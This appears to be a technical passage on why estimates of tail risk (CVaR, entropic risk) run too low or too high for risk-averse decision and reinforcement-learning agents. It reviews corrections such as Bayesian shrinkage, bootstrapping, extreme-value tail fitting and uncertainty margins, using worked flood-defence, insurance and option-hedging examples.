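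When Zhang and Guo removed the squared penalty in two tasks, rewards were lower for much of training but eventually reached a similar level. Costs also varied more between runs. This suggests that the penalty stabilises learning, but it does not show that the critic would overestimate risk without it, because Zhang and Guo never compared predicted with true costs. Their results are therefore not a measured counterexample to the findings by Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues that costs were underestimated.

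### What changes for a CVaR critic

Even if a critic predicts every average cost perfectly, the agent may not be able to tell from those predictions which action has the higher tail cost. In the town example, an agent with such a critic would choose the dike.

WCSAC, one of the methods Wu and colleagues use for comparison, addresses this by limiting CVaR instead of expected cost. It trains an additional estimator for the variance of the cost. Wu and colleagues set it to use the worst 10% of outcomes, and found that learning the variance from the critic's own predictions was less stable than using the disagreement within an ensemble. They suggest this may be one reason WCSAC performed worse than CAL. They compared the methods on rewards and costs and did not compare estimated CVaR with true CVaR, so their results do not show whether WCSAC underestimates the tail.

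The theory gives some indication of what to expect from a critic that learns the whole distribution of total cost. Each state can lead to many others, and the errors in their predicted costs widen the distribution that the critic learns, just as outcome noise does. If these errors are independent with standard deviation s, the extra variance W satisfies W = γ²(W + s²), so

W = γ²s²/(1 − γ²)

In the earlier example with three equally good actions, the error in the lowest prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.075. One step back, this spread can raise the CVaR at α = 0.95 by up to about 0.15, while selection lowers it by 0.08. Over many steps, selection lowers the CVaR by 8.4, while the spread raises it by at most about 1.1, and by only 0.06 if the true total cost is normal with a standard deviation of 5. Selection has the larger effect here because its downward errors add up in full,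 while the independent errors partly cancel.

A critic that learns from its own predictions may therefore underestimate CVaR even when each step alone would overestimate it. This depends on the best actions having similar tail costs in most states. If one action is clearly best in every state, selection has almost no effect, and the extra spread makes the estimated CVaR too high.

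## What the proposed corrections do to the bias

Most of the proposed corrections are for estimates that are too low. They raise the estimate or make it less variable, but none removes the inflation that outcome noise causes. An agent that corrects only one bias can therefore end up with a less accurate estimate than it started with.

| Correction | Selection bias | Small-sample shortfall | Inflation |
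|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink estimates towards a prior mean | Removed if the prior and the error model are right | Partly remains unless modelled | Partly remains unless modelled |
| Re-estimate the chosen action on fresh records | Removed from the reported number, except for action-wide error | Remains | Remains |
| Fit the reserve to a separate sample | Remains | Replaced by an upward bias | Remains |
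| Bootstrap from a fitted distribution | Mostly remains | Reduced, sometimes overcorrected | Remains |
| Extrapolate the tail from a fitted Pareto distribution | Can shrink or grow | Reduced if the fit is good | Remains |
| Keep sampling until one action is clearly lowest | Reduced | Reduced | Remains |
| Add a margin for uncertainty | Offset | Offset | Made worse |

### Bayesian shrinkage

An agent that compares posterior means instead of raw estimates has no selection bias, provided its prior and error model are right. If all estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinkage moves each the same fraction of the way toward the prior mean, so their order doesn't change. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which action the agent chooses.

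Suppose that the true tail costs of flood defences are normally distributed with a mean of €20 million and a standard deviation of €4 million. The estimate for a floodwall is €14 million, with an error whose standard deviation s is €4 million. The estimate for a bypass channel is €15 million, with s = €1 million. For normal errors, the posterior mean is

20 + w × (estimate − 20), with w = 4²/(4² + s²)

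For the floodwall, w is 0.5, so the posterior mean is €17 million. For the channel, w is 0.94, so the posterior mean is €15.3 million. The channel's posterior mean is therefore €1.7 million lower, although the floodwall has the lower raw estimate.

After shrinkage, a share w of any inflation that the error model leaves out remains. If outcome noise had raised both estimates by €2 million, the posterior mean would be €1 million too high for the floodwall and €1.9 million too high for the channel. The equal inflation would not have affected a comparison of the raw estimates, but after shrinkage it puts the action with the more precise estimate at a disadvantage. If the prior mean also came from estimates that were €2 million too high, both posterior means would be €2 million too high, and the inflation would not affect the comparison.

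#### Two Bayesian tail costs

A Bayesian agent can compute a tail cost in two ways. It can calculate the CVaR under each possible cost distribution and average the results, which gives the posterior mean of the CVaR. Or it can first combine the distributions, weighted by their probabilities, into a *posterior predictive distribution* and take the CVaR of that. The second figure is never lower, because the CVaR of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs.

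Suppose an action's cost is normal with standard deviation 1, and the agent's posterior for its mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At α = 0.95, the posterior mean of the CVaR is 2.06. The predictive distribution has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.118, so its CVaR is 2.31, which is higher by 0.24. Outcome noise with standard deviation 0.5 would inflate the CVaR by the same amount, because it widens the distribution as much as uncertainty about the mean does.

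The two figures can lead to different choices. A second action with the same standard deviation and a mean known to be 0.1 has a CVaR of 2.16 by either method. The first action has the lower posterior mean CVaR, but the second has the lower predictive CVaR. The agent needs the posterior mean to report the true tail cost without bias. The predictive CVaR is the better basis for a reserve because it is the tail cost the agent faces given everything it doesn't know.

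#### A wrong prior on rare catastrophes

With rare catastrophes, a wrong prior can do more damage than the bias it was supposed to remove. In the earlier example of a €100 million catastrophe with a true rate of 1%, estimates from 50 raw records averaged €19.7 million at α = 0.95, close to the true €20 million. Now suppose the agent's prior is a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, with a mean of 0.1% and the weight of 1,000 earlier trials. After k catastrophes in n trials, its posterior mean is

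(1 + k)/(1,000 + n)

With 50 records, the resulting tail cost averages only €2.9 million. Even two catastrophes in 50 trials raise the estimated rate to 0.29%. On average, the agent needs 800 records before its estimate reaches half the true rate, and 8,000 before it reaches 90% of the true rate.

The prior can also determine which action the agent takes. Suppose action A has led to one catastrophe in 500 trials and action B to none in 10. The last row of the table uses a prior with a mean of 1% and the weight of 100 trials.

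| Method | Estimated rate for A | Estimated rate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.20% | 0% | B |
| Prior mean of 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.10% | B |
| Prior mean of 1% | 0.33% | 0.91% | A |

If the prior in the last row is right, choosing B raises the expected tail cost by more than €11 million. An agent with the optimistic prior still prefers the action it has barely tested, as it would if it used the raw records.

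### Estimating again with fresh data

A simpler remedy is to choose an action using one set of records and estimate its tail cost from another. Errors in the second set didn't affect the choice, so they don't favour low estimates. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, 190 records of each and outcome noise of 0.5, the net bias was −0.09. Using a fresh sample of 190 records for the chosen action removes only the selection bias and leaves a net bias of +0.22, so the estimate is further from the truth but errs on the side of caution.

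Fresh records also don't reduce the selection bias caused by action-wide error, because the new records contain the same error. With 19,000 records and an action-wide error of standard deviation 0.2, the net bias for ten actions was −0.07, and a fresh sample would change it by less than 0.01. To remove this part of the selection bias, the engineers would have to re-estimate the chosen design with an independent damage model.

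Re-estimation makes the reported cost more accurate but does not improve the choice, and it makes the choice worse if the agent has to hold back records for it. When the town chose between the dike and the basin using estimates whose errors each had a standard deviation of €10 million, its average regret was €2.3 million. If the town sets aside half of its records for re-estimation, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 and the average regret rises to €3.4 million. If the town then drops the chosen design because the second estimate is disappointing, and tests others until one does well, the selection bias returns.

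#### Separate samples for the reserve and the cost

In *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs*, van Beesten, Koning and Morton also use a second sample, but to find an upper bound on the regret of a proposed action. The usual estimate of regret subtracts the lowest estimated CVaR from the proposed action's estimated CVaR, but the proposed action's estimate is itself too low on average. They therefore fit the reserve t to a separate sample of m outcomes and use the main sample of n outcomes to estimate the cost of that reserve.

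For the town's dike, the true CVaR at α = 0.8 is 30, but the usual estimate from five simulations averages 24.8. If the engineers set the reserve using five other simulations, the estimate averages 32.2, so the shortfall of 5.2 becomes an excess of 2.2. If they set the reserve using 50 simulations, the average falls to 30.2, even if they use only five to estimate its cost.

For large samples, the excess is about α/(2m f(q)), where q is the VaR and f is the density of the cost. The small-sample shortfall has the same formula, with the opposite sign and n in place of m. The bias therefore vanishes as m grows, even if n stays the same. Van Beesten and colleagues prove this for CVaR and entropic risk under mild conditions. They recommend making m much larger than n, because finding the reserve for one action takes little more than sorting its costs, while finding the best action can take a lot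 of computation.

The estimated regret is now too high on average, because the proposed action's estimate is too high and the lowest estimate is too low. The method deliberately leaves the selection bias in the lowest estimate because it makes the bound more cautious. An agent can repeat the calculation on several independent batches to get an approximate upper limit on its regret at a chosen confidence level.

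This bound applies to costs as recorded, so it cannot rule out a bad choice caused by uneven inflation. In the earlier example, where noisy records made action B look worse than A although B's true tail cost was 0.15 lower, the bound for A would approach zero as the samples grew. The method also needs simulations that are easy to run in large numbers. An agent with data on a few dozen historical disasters cannot draw another ten thousand to fit a reserve.

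The direction of the bias is uncertain for general coherent risk measures, which can take the worst case over several weighted averages of CVaRs. Fitting the reserves lowers the estimate, while picking the worst weighting in the sample raises it. Van Beesten and colleagues propose using another independent sample for the weighting, but they report no numerical tests of any of their estimators.

### The bootstrap and robust optimisation

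In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou try to correct both the small-sample shortfall and the choice that results from it. They use entropic risk, which for a cost X is

(1/a) × ln E[exp(aX)]

The number a > 0 measures the agent's risk aversion, and a larger a gives more weight to large losses. An insurer with the same risk aversion would charge a premium of at least the entropic risk to cover the loss in full.

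To estimate entropic risk, an agent can replace the expectation with the average over N records. That average is unbiased, but the estimate takes its logarithm, which is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate is too low on average.

Sadana and colleagues simulated an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10, scale 0.24 and mean 2.4. The true entropic risk is 2.74 at risk aversion a = 1 and 3.27 at a = 2. They drew 10,000 samples at each of four sizes: 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses. The more risk-averse the insurer, the more it underestimated the risk, and at high risk aversion the underestimate was still substantial with 500 losses. The gamma distribution has fairly light tails, but exp(aX) has heavy ones. At a = 2, its variance is about 200 million times its squared mean, so its average depends on losses that a sample of 500 will almost never contain.

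#### A bootstrap that allows for missing losses

The ordinary bootstrap can never produce a loss larger than the largest on record. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the records and draw from that. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the N recorded losses.
2. Calculate the entropic risk of the fitted mixture, for which there is a formula.
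3. Draw many samples of N losses from the mixture and compute the usual estimate for each.
4. Take the median amount by which these estimates fall short of the mixture's risk, and add it to the original estimate.

The result depends on how the agent fits the mixture. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, fits the bulk of the losses well but leaves the correction too small. One alternative divides the records into groups, estimates the entropic risk of each group and adjusts the mixture until simulated groups give a similar spread of estimates. In a test with 1,000 to 500,000 records, this correction shrank at about the same rate as the true bias. The other fits part of the mixture to the largest loss in each group. It takes less computation but tended to overestimate the risk.

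The corrections can also change the decision. In one example, an agent with a = 3 chooses among three projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. Under most estimators, the agent would choose the third project, which has the largest exposure, even with 10,000 records. Those estimates were far too low for the second and third projects, whose risk depends more on losses missing from the sample. With either of the two new corrections, the agent would choose the first project.

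The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary bootstrap. The version in this test reports the average of the resampled estimates, which is even lower than the original estimate. Kim and Hardy instead add the gap between the two to the original estimate.

#### Choosing a margin for an insurer

Robust optimisation protects against a misleading sample by choosing the action with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of plausible distributions. Sadana and colleagues include the distributions produced by moving each recorded scenario by up to a distance ε. They rule out several definitions of the set that are more common because these allow a small probability of an enormous loss, which makes the worst-case entropic risk infinite. If the loss is linear in the decision, their method amounts to adding a penalty of ε times the size of the agent's position.

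The agent still needs to choose ε. Cross-validation, the usual method, finds the best decision for each candidate ε on part of the records and tests it on the rest. But the tests use the same downward-biased estimate of entropic risk, and the bias is larger for riskier decisions, so cross-validation tends to pick too small an ε. Sadana and colleagues add their bootstrap correction to each test result before comparing them. Picking the lowest of twenty corrected results is another selection, which the procedure does not correct for.

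One experiment tested the correction on an insurer that sets coverage and premiums for five households with correlated gamma losses. The experiment ran 100 times for each sample size, with the insurer's risk measured on a million new draws. Both versions of the correction led to lower risk than ordinary cross-validation or no protection, and came close to an ideal ε chosen with the test data. Under ordinary cross-validation, ε was usually too small and the insurer charged lower premiums per unit of expected coverage. When the households' losses were only weakly correlated, the corrected methods overestimated the insurer's risk.

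The rise in premiums with more data needs a different explanation from the paper's, which is that estimates of the true risk become more accurate. With the scale of 0.45 used here, the entropic risk of a household's loss is infinite once a reaches about 2.2, and four of the five households have a higher a. Their estimated risk, and therefore the premium they will accept, would keep rising however many records they had.

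### Extrapolating from a fitted tail

Extreme value theory provides a way to estimate a tail when the agent has hardly any records from it. For most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution* with scale σ and shape ξ. A Pareto cost with index a has shape ξ = 1/a, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The CVaR is finite only if ξ is below 1.

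The agent picks a threshold below the VaR, fits σ and ξ to the costs above it and calculates

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where r is the share of costs above u divided by 1 − α. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records exceed a threshold of 10, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4. At α = 0.999, r is 100 and the estimated CVaR is 129. The usual estimate would rest on a single record, whereas this one uses a hundred.

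The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. The estimate is 88 at ξ = 0.3, 200 at ξ = 0.5, and about 3,500 at ξ = 0.9. With 100 exceedances, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14, so errors of 0.1 are common.

Such errors can make the estimate too high on average for a single action but too low for the action chosen from several. Suppose the true CVaR of each action is 129 and its estimate is equally likely to be 88 or 200. The estimate for a single action averages 144, while the lower of two independent estimates averages 116. Outcome noise is a separate problem, because the agent fits the tail of the recorded costs, which include the noise.

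#### Tests on a choice among five actions

Troop and colleagues tested the method at α = 0.999. They first estimated the CVaR of a single action in 1,000 runs, updating the estimate after each of 5,000 records. For most of the distributions they tried, the fitted tail did worse than the sample average when there were few records and better when there were more. In between, it was closer to the true CVaR in most runs but still had the higher root mean squared error, which suggests that it occasionally made very large errors early on. They had already discarded any threshold that gave a ξ above 0.9 to limit such errors.

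They then let an agent choose repeatedly among five actions with different tails. For the first 1,000 steps it chose at random, which gave it about 200 records of each action. After that, it took the action with the lowest estimated CVaR, except for a 10% chance of choosing at random at each step. At first the agent found the best action more often with the sample average, but the fitted tail eventually did better for generalised Pareto, lognormal and Weibull costs. The fitted tail is therefore least reliable when there are few records, which is when it is meant to help. The test measured how often the agent chose the best action, not the net bias of its estimates.

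#### Tests in reinforcement learning

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) extends the approach to agents that make a sequence of decisions. The algorithm changes each policy parameter slightly, re-estimates the CVaR of the total cost from the fitted tail, and adjusts the policy in the direction that lowers the CVaR. It simulates the original and changed policies with the same random numbers so that most of the chance error cancels. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, it uses the sample average instead. Davar and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed methods that rely on the sample average alone.

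Re-estimating the CVaR for every parameter is too slow for a neural network with thousands of parameters. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) solved this by computing all the adjustments at once from a differentiable version of the estimate. In a first test, where the best policy was known to have parameter values of 2 and −1, their method started from 4 and −3 and reached about 1.99 and −0.99 after 100 rounds. An agent trained on the sample average took a similar path.

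In the main test, agents learned to hedge a call option, which obliges the seller to pay out if a share price ends above an agreed level. The price started at 100, the agreed level was 140, and rare upward jumps caused the largest losses. Both agents minimised CVaR at α = 0.999. Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared their losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the highest option payouts:

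| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, sample average | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, sample average | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On ordinary paths, the two agents performed almost identically. On the extreme paths, the fitted tail reduced the mean loss by 43%. It kept its advantage with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. The smallest of these sets has only about 50 paths in the worst 0.1%.

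Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not mean overall risk fell by the same amount. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail lowered the CVaR faster at first, but after about 20 of the 50 rounds both methods had reached similar values. These results are compatible because the paths with the highest payouts are not necessarily the ones on which an agent loses most. The average loss on any 0.1% of paths is at most the CVaR at 0.999, so an agent can do much better on one such group and still have an equally bad tail overall.

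Their way of fitting the tail also has a built-in limit. It sets the shape to

ξ = ½ − (mean excess)²/(2 × variance of the excesses)

which can never reach 0.5. For costs with heavier tails, such as the Danish fire losses with a ξ of about 0.7, the fitted tail would be too light no matter how many records the agent had. Passing the statistical test for the threshold doesn't rule this out, since such a test can fail to detect a poor fit.

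### Sampling until the choice is clear

If an agent can collect more records, it can keep sampling until it is confident that it has found the action with the lowest CVaR, but Agrawal and colleagues proved that this requires some restriction on the tails. They also designed a procedure for cases where a suitable bound is known. The agent sets the largest acceptable probability of a wrong choice, and the procedure determines which action to sample next and when to stop. As that probability approaches zero, the average number of samples comes close to the minimum for any procedure with the same guarantee.

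Suppose two actions have normally distributed costs with standard deviation σ, and their true tail costs differ by 0.2σ. By a rough calculation, the agent needs about 820 records of each action at α = 0.95, and about 2,850 at α = 0.99, to have a 95% chance of choosing correctly. If there are nine other actions, each with a true tail cost 0.2σ higher than the best one's, about 2,000 records of each are enough at α = 0.95. Halving the gap quadruples these numbers, and an agent that doesn't know the gap in advance needs more records. If two actions have the same true tail cost, a rule that keeps collecting records until one is clearly better may never stop.

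These procedures limit the chance of regret from sampling error, but the reported estimate can still be too low. The agent stops sampling when one action's estimate is far enough below the others, which tends to happen when that estimate is too low. The guarantee also covers only the recorded costs, so if these are inflated more for some actions than for others, the agent can still pick the worse action with high confidence.

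### When a margin leads the agent to reject a safe action

Many cautious agents add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, as Wu and colleagues' cost critics do. The margin offsets the two downward biases, but it can also lead the agent to reject a safe enough action if outcome noise has already inflated the estimates.

Suppose a town accepts only designs whose tail cost at α = 0.95 is at most €16 million. The cost of a new design is normal with a mean of €10 million and a standard deviation of €2 million, so its true tail cost is €14.1 million and the town should accept it. The outcome noise in the engineers' 100 records has a standard deviation of €1.5 million, and they add a margin of two standard errors to their estimate of the tail cost. The table gives the averages in millions of euros.

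| | Accurate records | Noisy records |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated tail cost | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Estimate plus margin | 15.0 | 16.3 |

On average, the noise and the margin together push the design over the limit, though neither would alone. The town rejects it in about two thirds of samples. If the alternative is an established design with a true tail cost of €15.5 million and 10,000 accurate records, its estimate plus margin is about €15.6 million, so the town builds that one instead, and the town's caution raises the true tail cost by €1.4 million.

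The town could avoid this by removing the inflation before it adds the margin. For simulated prices, the jackknife can remove most of it. For recorded damages, the engineers could assess some outcomes twice, with independent errors. Half the average squared difference between the two assessments estimates the noise variance. If costs and noise are both normal, the engineers can subtract this estimate from the variance of the records, which gives a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 and the correct tail cost of €14.1 million.

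This correction can also be too large. If the engineers estimate the standard deviation of the noise as €1.8 million instead of €1.5 million, the corrected tail cost is €13.6 million, which is €0.5 million too low.
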